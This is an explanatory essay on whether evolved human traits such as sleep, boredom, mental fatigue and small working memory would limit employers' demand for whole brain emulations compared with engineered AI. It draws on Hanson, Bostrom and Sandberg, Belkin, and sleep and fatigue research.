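# Whether evolutionary constraints would limit the economic use of whole brain emulations

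## Brain emulations as workers, and the argument against them

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to reproduce that person's thinking and behaviour. No human emulation exists, but the idea has interested economists because a working emulation could do a person's job, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. Some economists and futurists conclude that emulations would take over most of the world's work. Others reply that a copied brain would keep the traits that evolved for survival, including sleep and boredom, and that employers would always prefer AI made for the job.

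### What an emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides building an emulation into three steps. First, technicians would scan a brain by preserving it, cutting it into pieces and imaging every piece finely enough to show the thinnest connections between cells. The consensus at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap was that this needs a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Second, software would trace the cells in the images, find the synapses, which are the junctions where one cell signals to another, and identify each cell's type. Neuroscientists would have to supply a mathematical model of how each type responds to incoming signals. Third, a computer would run the models together, wired as in the scan, along with a simulated body and possibly simulated surroundings.

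None of this requires much knowledge of how the brain as a whole produces thought. Builders would need good models of the parts and enough theory to know which data matter, but they would not need to explain why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) had earlier made the same point in *If Uploads Come First*, where he compared emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of machine. Programmers who know the language a program is written in can port it without understanding what it does.

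The word "emulation" also has an exact sense. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives inputs I, moves to its next state by a rule f, and produces outputs by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model *simulates* the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if its internal rule is also the same as the brain's, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain model is unlikely to meet that standard exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny initial differences then grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise.

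Under this definition, a builder who reproduces f also reproduces the parts of f that make people tired. In the roadmap's success criteria, the lowest level that counts as a working emulation must show basic activity typical of a human brain, such as slow-wave sleep. Higher levels require the full human range of behaviour and learning, and then the memories and skills of one particular person. An employer would look for a further level, at which the emulation can perform all the tasks of a job normally done by humans.

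To train an AI system on data, developers choose a structure and run a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs score well on large quantities of text, images or other material. Unlike the makers of a brain emulation, they don't scan anyone's brain. The term "engineered AI" covers these systems and any others that people build or train for their tasks. Developers may understand the finished system almost as poorly as the makers of an emulation would understand theirs, but they decide what to train it for.

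### Copying, saving and speed

Because an emulation is software, its owner could copy it. In *The Age of Em*, his book on the economics of emulations, which he calls "ems", Hanson (2016) describes a new copy as having exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original, with experiences that diverge from then on. A firm could pay to train one worker and then make as many copies as its hardware could run. People can't be copied, so educating the thousandth programmer costs as much as educating the first.

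The owner could also save an emulation and start it again later from the same state. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store an archive copy at least once every five minutes of their own experience. Archives protect against hardware failure and let an employer return to the same well-prepared state as often as needed. The employer could therefore make a copy for one task and then end or retire it. Hanson calls such a short-lived copy a "spur".

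An emulation's speed is also adjustable, because running the same model on more hardware makes it think faster. Hanson expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, between about a millionth of human speed and a million times human speed. If so, an hour of work, as the emulation experiences it, would cost about the same whether it takes an hour by the clock or, at a thousand times human speed, 3.6 seconds. Running faster would deliver the result sooner, which is worth money mainly where other people or machines are waiting for it.

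### Hanson's scenario

Of these properties, copying affects wages the most. Hanson explained why in his 1994 paper with the example of an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with no job, spouse or possessions. She may still agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough at contract law to have a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, no donor is needed, because the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer adds to the supply and lowers the wage slightly, until it reaches the least this lawyer would accept and the copying stops.

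Even if most emulations refused to reason like this, a small willing minority would produce nearly the same outcome, provided it had too many members to agree to keep wages high. Other lawyers would then have to compete with unlimited copies of the most willing one. High pay also attracts new human lawyers, but each takes more than two decades to raise and educate. Emulated lawyers could enter the trade as fast as factories could build computers and lenders could finance them.

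How far would wages fall? Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would come down to a sum of costs, which in symbols is

w = h + T/N + p

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, N is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of work. The middle term shrinks quickly. If training cost $1 million and ten thousand copies shared the bill, each would have to earn back only $100. What remains is mostly hardware. In *The Age of Em* Hanson puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its utilities, once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful "tweaks" are available. A tweak is a small change to an emulation that needs little understanding of the brain, such as imitating the effect of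 a drug.

The rest of the scenario follows from cheap, copyable labour. Most wages go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people. They work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it, mostly in virtual offices, and short-lived copies do most of the work. Because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce machines, the economy doubles every few weeks. Biological humans lose their jobs, but those who own shares or other capital grow rich from the expansion. Hanson does not describe the emulations as miserable, since they need not suffer hunger or physical pain and competition favours people who like to work.

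All of this depends on Hanson's assumption that when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability, so that for a substantial period nothing else can do what an emulated person does. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), disputed the evidence for this. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, was told 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, and inferred that centuries of work remained. Published surveys of AI researchers gave less than fifty years. Alexander added that engineers have seldom succeeded by copying biology: cars do not run on imitation muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. Alexander has proved right that other AI would come first, but it is still unclear what employers would do with emulations if they arrived later, in a world already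 full of capable AI.

### "Lena" and the charge of legacy code

"Lena" (2021), a short story by the British writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm, made the idea of emulations as workers familiar to a wider public. It describes Miguel Acevedo, the first man to have his brain scanned and stored as an executable file, called MMAcevedo. Researchers and companies run millions of instances of the file at any moment. Scanned people in the story drive vehicles, write reports and translate languages, and their operators have ways to compel them. The title refers to a 1972 magazine photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades as a standard test image. Thousands of people used her picture, as they did the copy of Acevedo's brain in the story.

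Hughes did not offer the story as a forecast. MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (February 2022) linked to a later post in which Hughes said that "Lena" is not about uploading, and one commenter said that readers had argued over hypothetical brain scans while barely noticing its commentary on the present. Still, the story's setting implies an economic claim that if companies put scanned people to routine work, then scanned people must be cheaper or more capable than the other AI on the market.

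Misha Belkin's 2026 essay *Lena, or the road not taken* denies that claim. Belkin writes that around the year 2000, brain uploads and AI that could pass for human in conversation looked equally remote, and a sensible person would have bet against living to see either. Such AI now exists, while brain mapping has got as far as the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. AI systems already match or exceed fictional uploads at many of the tasks they perform in stories, including report writing, software development and translation. Belkin concludes that there will probably never be economic demand for the abilities of simulated human brains.

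The essay gives two reasons for this. One is that AI arrived before emulations and has taken the jobs, which would count against emulations even if the human brain were superbly suited to office work. Belkin's other reason is that a simulated brain still carries "legacy code" from its evolution. Programmers use the term for old software that stays in use because replacing it is too hard. Natural selection did not favour brains for being good at tasks that did not yet exist. Belkin allows that human minds are uniquely flexible, but compares using an emulation to write computer code with using a person to do long division. The second reason is the larger claim, since it would hold even if somebody produced a perfect emulation tomorrow.

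Long division is a favourable example for Belkin's side because it has a short, exact procedure that a cheap chip performs billions of times faster than a person. Any employer would use the chip. The comparison assumes that negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward is like long division in this respect.

The basic argument predates the essay. Mark Bahner, a reader commenting at Econlib (2017), objected to Hanson that programs that act truly human would stay extremely rare. He argued that people would want programs that don't get distracted, need sleep, or feel jealousy or greed. Bahner expected superintelligent AI within a few decades but did not expect it to consist of emulations.

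### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case against emulated labour runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction in ancestral surroundings, and this left it ill suited to modern work.
2. A faithful emulation keeps the features that make the brain ill suited.
3. Copying, choosing which people to scan, and editing cannot remove those features while the result remains an emulation.
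4. Engineered AI is free of them.
5. Employers choose whichever system gives more output for its cost.

The conclusion is that emulated labour would find little or no demand.

The second premise is the safest because it nearly follows from the definition of an emulation. A model without the brain's internal rule is not an emulation of that brain. The first premise is harder to assess. People do tire and forget, but "ill suited" is a comparison, and a brain that is badly adapted to office work can still do it better than anything else available. That was true for most of history, which is why firms hired people.

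Much of the dispute is about premise 3. One reply relies on selection. In his 1994 paper Hanson argued that investors would seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, and in the later book he expects emulations to tend to be workaholics. Such selection could do a lot to secure traits that vary between people, such as diligence or a taste for routine, but it can't remove a trait that every candidate shares, such as the need for sleep. That would take editing, which Hanson is cautious about. In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, which machines can run but people can hardly read. On that view, tweaks are possible but a thorough redesign is not. There is also a risk of making premise 3 true by definition. If every edit large enough to remove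 a constraint turns the result into something other than an emulation, the premise is true, but it no longer helps an employer decide whether to buy the edited mind.

Premise 4 requires engineered AI to be the better choice for buyers even after they account for its weaknesses. The fact that AI systems do not sleep is not enough to show this. A system trained largely on human writing might pick up human habits, and training could introduce weaknesses that no brain has.

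The fifth premise has unusual force here because of Hanson's own result that emulation wages would fall to about the cost of the hardware. A human worker whom a machine outperforms can often stay employed by accepting lower pay, but an emulation at that wage has almost nothing left to give up. Emulations and engineered AI both rent scarce computing capacity, or "compute", and the owner of a data centre will let it to whoever can pay more. If engineered AI earns more from an hour of compute, the emulation cannot undercut it. But an emulation would outbid engineered AI wherever it produces more for the money, even with all its evolved habits.

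Writers on emulated labour disagree at different points in this chain. Hanson expects very high demand if emulations arrive well before other AI reaches human level. Belkin expects almost none. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, accepts that copying a mind into a machine may succeed but predicts that the copies would almost certainly go insane, so nobody would get cheap labour from them. Judging by the title of a 2012 paper in the reading list of EA Forum's *Whole brain emulation*, Carl Shulman treated emulations as a problem of trust and asked whether people could use untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones. Alexander argued against premise 3 at Slate Star Codex, saying that simulated stimulants could keep an emulation's mind from ever drifting off its task, but he doubted that emulations would come before engineered AI.

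## What an evolutionary constraint is, and which ones a computer removes

An evolutionary constraint is a feature of the human mind or brain that exists because of how natural selection worked and that lowers output at a task people want done today. A good sense of direction evolved, but it doesn't lower an accountant's output, so it is not a constraint on accountancy. Whether a feature is a constraint can depend on the job, since a readiness to look up at every movement slows a proofreader but helps a lifeguard.

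Here, a feature of the human mind lowers output if a mind that lacked it, but otherwise worked the same way on the same hardware, would produce more. Without a comparison like this, anything people do imperfectly would count as a constraint.

### Mismatch, trade-offs and physical limits

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines a mismatch as a trait that does harm in a different environment that it did not do in the one where it evolved. Its clearest example is water insects that find ponds by the polarised light that water reflects. Solar panels reflect such light even more strongly, and the insects lay their eggs on them. Researchers measured the reflections, gave several species a choice of surfaces, and then made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive by adding white borders.

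Harm in this definition means harm to fitness or welfare, but an employer cares about output, and a trait can reduce one without reducing the other. The 2026 psychology paper *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes the human taste for sugar as a rule to eat sweet food at once. The rule helped when ripe fruit was scarce and now damages people's health. An emulation without a real body cannot become diabetic, and a taste for sugar would hardly slow its work, so this mismatch is not a constraint on the work. Slow nerve signals, by contrast, do limit how fast a person can think, even though no change of surroundings made them a problem, since they were just as slow on the savannah.

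A trade-off that is still worth making is not a constraint either. Suppose an engineer could give an emulated nurse perfect concentration on patients' charts, but the nurse would then miss alarms in the next room. Distractibility makes the nurse worse at chart work, but noticing the alarms makes up for it, and the trait should be judged by its net effect on the whole job. *The Evolutionary Misfit*, a 2025 paper on evolutionary medicine, traces many human vulnerabilities to compromises and historical accidents instead of design flaws, and some old compromises are still good ones.

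Physical limits are different because they bind any thinking system, whoever built it. All computers use energy, and no signal travels faster than light, so limits like these give engineered AI no advantage over an emulation. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) distinguishes constraints, such as stability and thermodynamics, from history. Both shape complex objects, he argues, and history plays a larger part as complexity grows. A single weakness often has both sources. Any system with finite computing capacity must, for physical reasons, leave some information unexamined, but a person's inability to hold more than a handful of items in mind at once is largely a result of history.

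### Why evolution left room for improvement

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives a method for judging when people could improve on an evolved trait. It came out in the same year as their roadmap for emulation, but was written about drugs, genetic changes and surgery. The method starts with what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed change would be an improvement, why did humans not evolve that way already? If nobody can answer this, the proposal deserves suspicion, because the change may have a drawback that no one has noticed. The paper describes three kinds of good answer, and all three apply to the brain.

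Some evolutionary constraints come from trade-offs that have since changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. A larger or more active brain therefore needed more food, which was often scarce, and the mother's birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. Rich societies now have plenty of food, and surgeons can perform Caesarean sections, so a brain that once would have needed too much food or been too large at birth might now be worth having.

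The demands on the brain have changed as well. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, contrasts scanning the surroundings for predators with concentrating on a spreadsheet for hours. Our ancestors needed to scan more than they needed the long concentration that office work requires, which some workers now take stimulants to achieve.

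Another answer is that evolution's standard of success differs from ours. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg list boredom, anxiety and envy of other people's status among the feelings that may have been essential for reproduction but make people miserable. A drug that dulled these feelings could be an improvement by human standards even if it would have left an ancestor with fewer children.

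Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish what would be good for the individual from what would be good for society, and they list "useful forms of economic productivity" under the second. An employer's standard is narrower than either. When boredom drives someone out of a pointless job, the employer loses a worker, but the worker may benefit greatly. An emulation would therefore have reason to keep some of the traits that limit its output.

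The remaining answer is that evolution could not reach the better design, or has not had time to. Living cells cannot make high-performance silicon chips, even if such chips would have been useful in a brain. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the design worse even though some large change would improve it. One example is the ε4 variant of the apolipoprotein E gene, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but also makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. Selection can keep such a variant for its benefits, even though the ideal would be separate genes that give the benefits without the disease.

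As for time, Bostrom and Sandberg cite figures for how quickly a useful gene spreads. If the gene raises fitness by a fraction s, the number of generations it needs to get from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it is roughly

t = 9.2/s

Human brains have had almost no chance to evolve for paperwork, because writing is only about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations of 25 years. A gene with an advantage of 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread to half of a population, and one with an advantage of 10 per cent takes 92 generations. A gene that helped only with reading would have needed an advantage of about 4 per cent in every generation since writing began to have reached half of humanity by now, and during most of those generations few people could read.

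### Tinkering, and stories about origins

Premise 1 claims that natural selection left the brain ill suited to modern work. Its best-known biological support is Jacob's essay, in which he objected to comparing natural selection with an engineer. An engineer follows a plan and uses materials and machines made for the purpose, and a good one gets close to the best that the technology of the day allows. Selection works more like a tinkerer who makes a radio cabinet out of a broken chair. Lungs, for example, probably began as pouches in the gullets of fish that lived in stagnant pools and swallowed air.

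Jacob's last example is the human brain. He wrote that new cortex grew over older structures that govern emotion and never fully controlled them, and he compared this to fitting a jet engine to a horse cart. He took this picture from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, and neuroscientists have since largely abandoned its sharp division between an old emotional brain and a new reasoning one. Jacob's general point that evolution reuses old parts doesn't depend on that division. But a brain built from reused parts may still work well. Jacob also wrote that selection keeps adjusting its products over immense periods, and Hanson believes this long adjustment integrated the brain's parts unusually well.

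Other biologists have warned against assuming that each trait has a purpose. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, took their title from the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on rounded arches always creates such spaces, but mosaics of the evangelists fill these so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of making the same mistake with animals by dividing an organism into traits, inventing a use for each, and explaining any flaw as a trade-off for some advantage elsewhere.

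Gould and Lewontin illustrated the danger with a study of bluebirds. A researcher placed a stuffed male near two nests on three occasions, ten days apart. The resident males attacked it and their own mates at first, but less each time. He concluded that males guard against infidelity before the eggs appear and relax afterwards. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might simply have recognised the same dummy. When another team repeated the work with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. The team gave an evolutionary explanation for this too, suggesting that mates might be scarcer in that species. If the theory could explain either result, neither result was strong evidence for it.

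People who write about emulations could easily make up evolutionary histories for a trait like boredom. It might have evolved to push foragers on to fresh ground, or it might be a by-product of the way brains learn. We don't need to know which is true to find out whether boredom slows an emulated clerk. A by-product of selection that reduces output is as much an evolutionary constraint as an adaptation that does so. The origin matters later, if someone wants to remove the trait and needs to know what else depends on it. When several incompatible histories seem plausible, Bostrom and Sandberg advise working out what each would imply for the proposed change, and then either gambling on the likelier ones or gathering more evidence.

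### What changes when the brain becomes software

Hanson treats the mind as software that has only ever been able to run on the brain. In *A Tangled Task Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes brain hardware as good at memory and at doing many things in parallel, but terrible at communicating with outside systems. If that hardware could never change, he expects machines would eventually do everything better and more cheaply. An emulation would run the same software on hardware that keeps improving.

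Moving a brain to a computer eases some human limits and leaves others unchanged, depending on whether the limit comes from the body and its biological hardware, the brain's architecture (how it organises its processing), or the person's motives.

| Kind of limit | Example | What happens to it in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Body and wet hardware | Skull size | No skull prevents growth, but the copied brain starts at its old size |
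| Body and wet hardware | Food | The emulation runs on electricity |
| Body and wet hardware | Ageing tissue | Simulated cells age only if programmers make them age |
| Body and wet hardware | Slow signals | Faster hardware speeds up all signals together |
| Architecture | Small working memory, the few items a person can keep in mind at once | Stays |
| Architecture | One deliberate train of thought | Stays in each copy |
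| Architecture | Distractibility | Stays |
| Motive | Boredom | Stays |
| Motive | Concern for status | Stays |
| Motive | Wish for rest | Stays, even with no muscles to tire |
| Unsettled | Need for sleep | Depends on what sleep does |

The entries for the body need qualification, because a limit's effects can remain after the limit is gone. Hanson notes that limited brain volume restricted how many mental tools evolution could fit into a head. An emulation has only the neurons and connections that fit in the original skull, and somebody would have to work out how to add more. Similarly, an emulation doesn't need food, but if natural selection left out a useful circuit to save energy, the emulation will lack it too.

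Running an emulation faster eases evolutionary constraints less than it seems to. A signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross a living brain takes 10 microseconds in an emulation running a thousand times faster, but everything else in the mind speeds up by the same factor. The emulation still goes through the same number of steps to reach a conclusion and makes the same mistakes along the way. On Hanson's estimate of hardware costs, each conclusion is also no cheaper to reach.

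Making more copies does not enlarge working memory either. Two copies can follow two trains of thought, but they have to explain their thinking to each other, as any two colleagues do. An employer gains by dividing a problem between them when its parts can be worked on separately. More copies do not make it easier to solve a problem that one person must hold in mind all at once, because each copy can hold only part of it.

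Not needing a biological body would give an emulation a large advantage over humans, who need food, fall ill and retire. It would matter much less in competition with engineered AI, which doesn't need one either. The dispute over how emulations compare with engineered AI is therefore mainly about the limits an emulation keeps, which are its architecture and motives.

### Sleep, long division and language

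Sleep could belong in any of the three groups. Part of its function may be to save energy or to repair and clean tissue, which an emulation doesn't need. Sleep may also have a computational function. Many neuroscientists think it helps to sort memories or to rebalance connections that the day's learning has strengthened. If so, an emulation that skipped sleep would get steadily worse at learning, and sleeping would still be a worthwhile trade-off. Sleep might even reflect a physical limit, if every system that learns continuously needs some period of upkeep. Sleepiness, the felt pressure to stop, acts as a motive and could persist even if an emulation no longer needed sleep.

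Bostrom and Sandberg use sleep to show when their method gives reason for caution. They are optimistic about increasing the brain's energy supply, because they can see what limited it in the past and why that limit no longer applies. They are warier of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy. The 2021 version makes the same judgement. A builder of emulations would be in a similar position at first, but unlike a doctor, she could start two copies from the same saved state, suppress sleep in one, and compare their work. Until someone can do that, or neuroscientists find the answer another way, it is too early to call sleep an evolutionary constraint on emulated work.

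Long division raises a different difficulty, which is deciding what counts as the worker and what counts as its tools. Brains are bad at long division. Bostrom and Sandberg report that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and that the brain handles numbers with circuits closely linked to those it uses for locating objects in space. Belkin is right that nobody should hire a mind to do long division, but accountants aren't hired for that either. They use tools for the arithmetic and are employed for other work.

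Suppose an accountant has to do 300 divisions in a day. At two minutes each by hand, they would take ten hours, more than a full working day, but at five seconds each on a calculator they would take only 25 minutes. The accountant's brain is no faster at arithmetic, but its slowness now has little effect on output. An emulation could do at least as well, since it already runs on a computer and its owner could put a calculator in its virtual office. A fair test of output therefore lets each worker use the tools normally available.

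Tools help this much only when a worker can hand over part of the job in a few words and get back a short answer, as with division. Small working memory is harder to compensate for, because notes and screens can store the parts of a problem but someone still has to see how they fit together. The argument from tools is also risky for Belkin's opponents. Accountants remained useful after the calculator because they still had other work to do. If engineered AI can do the whole job, including deciding which questions to ask, then an emulation equipped with that AI is just an expensive way of passing messages to it.

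Language is an evolved feature that does not seem to be a constraint. People talked long before offices existed, and office work now relies mostly on speech and writing. Reading is far too recent to have evolved for its own sake, but it largely uses the neural machinery of speech. This works less well for some people. Dyslexia may arise from small variations in how the brain processes the sounds of speech, and Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that it would be rarer if our ancestors had depended on reading for a couple of million years. Most people still learn to read well enough to do jobs that require it.

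Language suits office work partly because people built offices for people who talk. In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson lists as one advantage of human-like minds that a great many tools and standards already assume a brain like ours. Bostrom and Sandberg recommend adapting surroundings to people as a complement to changing the people. They mention the computer industry, which seems to have become a refuge for workers with Asperger's syndrome who like structure and detail and find face-to-face communication hard. But if engineered AI systems came to do most office work and exchanged data in some faster form, a worker who needed everything in sentences would be slow, and language would become a constraint without any change in the brain.

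### Why evolutionary origin is not enough

Evolutionary biologists would call the speech circuits that now serve for reading an "exaptation", a feature that is useful now but arose for another role, or for none. Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed the term in *Exaptation*, keeping "adaptation" for features that natural selection built for their present role. Their best-known example is feathers. In one common account, which they use without endorsing, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, then larger feathers on the arms helped to catch insects, and feathers were only later used for flight. Even if feathers first evolved for warmth, it doesn't follow that they must be bad for flying.

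Gould and Vrba end with a disagreement about the human brain between Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, the two discoverers of natural selection. Wallace believed that people in what he considered primitive societies had brains as good as any European's but left most of that capacity unused. He reasoned that selection could not have built the brain, because it can build only for immediate use. As Gould and Vrba explain Darwin's view, selection certainly built the brain for some set of functions, but such an intricate structure can also work in countless ways unrelated to those functions. Gould and Vrba conclude that most of what the brain now does to help people survive is exaptation.

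Premise 1 relies on an inference much like Wallace's. Belkin is right that selection did not prepare brains for present-day tasks, and calculations of how slowly genes spread support this. But that is a reason not to expect brains to suit those tasks perfectly, which is weaker than a reason to expect them to suit the tasks badly. Lloyd and colleagues' definition of "mismatch" allows for this. A trait that evolved in one environment may be neutral or even beneficial in another, so they use the word only when someone can show harm.

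Exaptation does not prove that brains are good at office work either. Gould and Vrba expected that a feature put to a new use would seldom be perfect for it at first, and that selection would then refine it, as it refined feathers for flight. Selection has hardly refined brains for reading, accountancy or programming. Schooling and tools partly make up for this, but a designer starting afresh could probably build something better at many of these tasks. To establish premise 1 for a particular job, its defenders would have to identify a trait such as tiredness or a small working memory, measure the loss it causes at that job, and check that the loss shrinks when they remove the cause, as the insect researchers did for solar panels.

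## Fatigue, sleep and narrow attention at work

Psychologists have measured how much people's work suffers when they sleep too little, stay too long at one task or have to keep too many things in mind. A faithful emulation would probably start out with all of these weaknesses. Its employer could avoid most of the effects of tiredness by copying it while it was rested, but the copies would have the same narrow attention as the original.

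### Lost sleep

In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published an experiment on long-term sleep loss in 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. Some went three nights without sleep, and the researchers randomly assigned the others to spend four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance on every test got worse as the days went by. The participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed, so they were largely unaware of how far they had declined.

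The paper's summary equates nights of six hours or less with up to two nights of no sleep. *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, from soon.works, separates the six-hour and four-hour groups behind that figure. The six-hour group ended up about as impaired as people who had missed one night of sleep, both in lapses of attention and on a test of matching digits to symbols. Only the four-hour group reached the two-night level, and its speed at mental addition and subtraction fell just to the one-night level.

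Van Dongen's team also found that lapses rose almost in proportion to the time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18, which adds up to some 30 excess hours over a fortnight. With four hours in bed, the excess is about 58 hours. An employer who cut an emulation's nights from eight hours to six would gain two waking hours a day, or 12.5 per cent, but the emulation's attention would lapse more often with each passing day. More severe cuts noticeably impair performance within a week. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for seven days. Reactions in the three-hour group slowed, and the number that took longer than half a second rose steadily all week.

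A rested person can stay awake for a normal day with little loss of performance. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, well-rested participants performed almost equally well throughout 16 waking hours. A group on short sleep, tested after 21 hours awake, was less vigilant, thought more slowly and was in a worse mood. So for a worker who sleeps enough, sleep reduces output mainly by taking up eight hours in which the worker produces nothing.

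Some people cope with sleep loss much better than others. *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin, 2004) describes an experiment in which researchers deprived the same people of sleep twice. The drop in a person's self-rated vigour the first time predicted the second drop almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. A firm deciding whom to scan could look for people who hold up well at the end of a long shift, though even they would need to sleep eventually.

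### Tiring of a task

Attention also fades within minutes of starting a dull task, even in people who have slept well. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, much as a radar operator watches for faint signals. Their success rate fell by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the first half-hour.

Rest restores some of this. In a later experiment, 71 people spent an hour listening for an odd sound among repeated ones, with two breaks of one, five or ten minutes. Those who had longer breaks reacted faster afterwards, but their performance declined more steeply during the next stretch of work.

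Hanson uses a simpler rule in *The Age of Em*. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he puts the loss from mental fatigue at about 0.1 per cent of performance per minute of work, and the recovery at 1 per cent per minute of rest. If a worker loses a per minute at work and regains b per minute at rest, then W minutes of work need R minutes of rest, where

aW = bR

With Hanson's figures, R is a tenth of W. An hour's work lowers performance by 6 per cent, and six minutes' rest restores it. Over that hour the worker averages 97 per cent of their best. In 66 minutes, including the break, they do as much as a tireless worker would in about 58, so tiredness reduces output by about 12 per cent.

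Other estimates of the rest people need are higher. The University of Virginia described a model that Baucells and Zhao used to find the best timetable for a teacher with a long day of exams to mark. The timetable has seven and a half hours of marking and three 45-minute breaks, so breaks take up 23 per cent of the day, against 9 per cent under Hanson's rule. Baucells and Zhao considered their assumptions about fatigue reasonable, but different assumptions would give a different timetable. Research has not settled which assumptions are right. Schumann and colleagues reviewed work on rest breaks and concluded that both the theory and the methods for studying how rest restores attention are still inadequate.

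Hanson's rates are therefore rough, but the exact figure is not very important. Even if breaks filled a quarter of the working day, an employer would lose far less time to them than to sleep and free time, which take up half to two thirds of every 24 hours.

### Two explanations of mental fatigue

In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) argued that the feeling of effort signals the brain's estimate that its mental processes would be better used on something else. The processes that people use for demanding tasks can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them for one task means giving up others. On this account, a student doing equations beside a phone should tire of the work sooner than a student in an empty room.

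In *A Neuro-metabolic Account of Why Daylong Cognitive Work Alters the Control of Economic Decisions*, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) suggested that mental fatigue arises because hard thinking builds up glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other, and the brain makes further effort less attractive to limit the buildup. They gave 40 people more than six hours of mental tasks, which were hard for one group and easy for the other, and scanned their brains. By the end, the hard-task group had more glutamate in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control, and had shifted towards choices that brought quick rewards for little effort. The sample was small, and extra glutamate could accompany fatigue without causing it.

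If Kurzban is right, an emulation would tire much as a person does, because weighing alternatives is part of how the mind works. An employer could remove distractions from the virtual office, but the emulation would still remember that more interesting things exist. A very dull job might feel like an effort from the first minute, even to a copy that had just woken up.

On Wiehler's account, whether an emulation gets tired would depend largely on what its builders simulate. If they modelled the glutamate around the cells, it would build up and cause fatigue, as in a living brain. They could also hold the glutamate level constant, which no employer can do for a living brain, but they might not know what else in the brain depends on it.

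An employer can use a rested emulation without settling this dispute. A saved file records the glutamate level and the brain's current estimate of its options, so reloading the file restores both.

### Starting again from a rested copy

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a way to keep emulated workers fresh. The owner saves an emulation's state at regular intervals and finds the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, the owner starts a copy from that moment and deletes it as soon as the task is done, which frees the hardware for another fresh copy. Human productivity varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and a sleeping worker produces nothing. Shulman thought this method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

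Hanson's spurs are short-lived copies of emulations that start work fresh and last no longer than a working day. Many of their tasks take about one subjective hour. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

Most of that saving comes from sleep and leisure. If an emulation lives a normal day and works for 12 of its 24 hours, its employer pays for two hours of hardware for every hour worked, or three if it works for only eight. If a fresh copy works for an hour without a break and then ends, the employer pays for only that hour.

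| Working pattern | Hours of hardware per hour worked |
|---|---|
| Fresh copy for each one-hour task | 1.0 |
| Six-minute break after each hour, with no sleep or leisure | 1.1 |
| 12 hours' work in every 24 | 2.0 |
| 8 hours' work in every 24 | 3.0 |
| 8 hours' work a day, five days a week | 4.2 |

Running the emulation faster while it sleeps would not lower these figures. At a thousand times human speed, it could finish a night's sleep in about half a minute, but the extra hardware needed to run that fast would cancel the saving.

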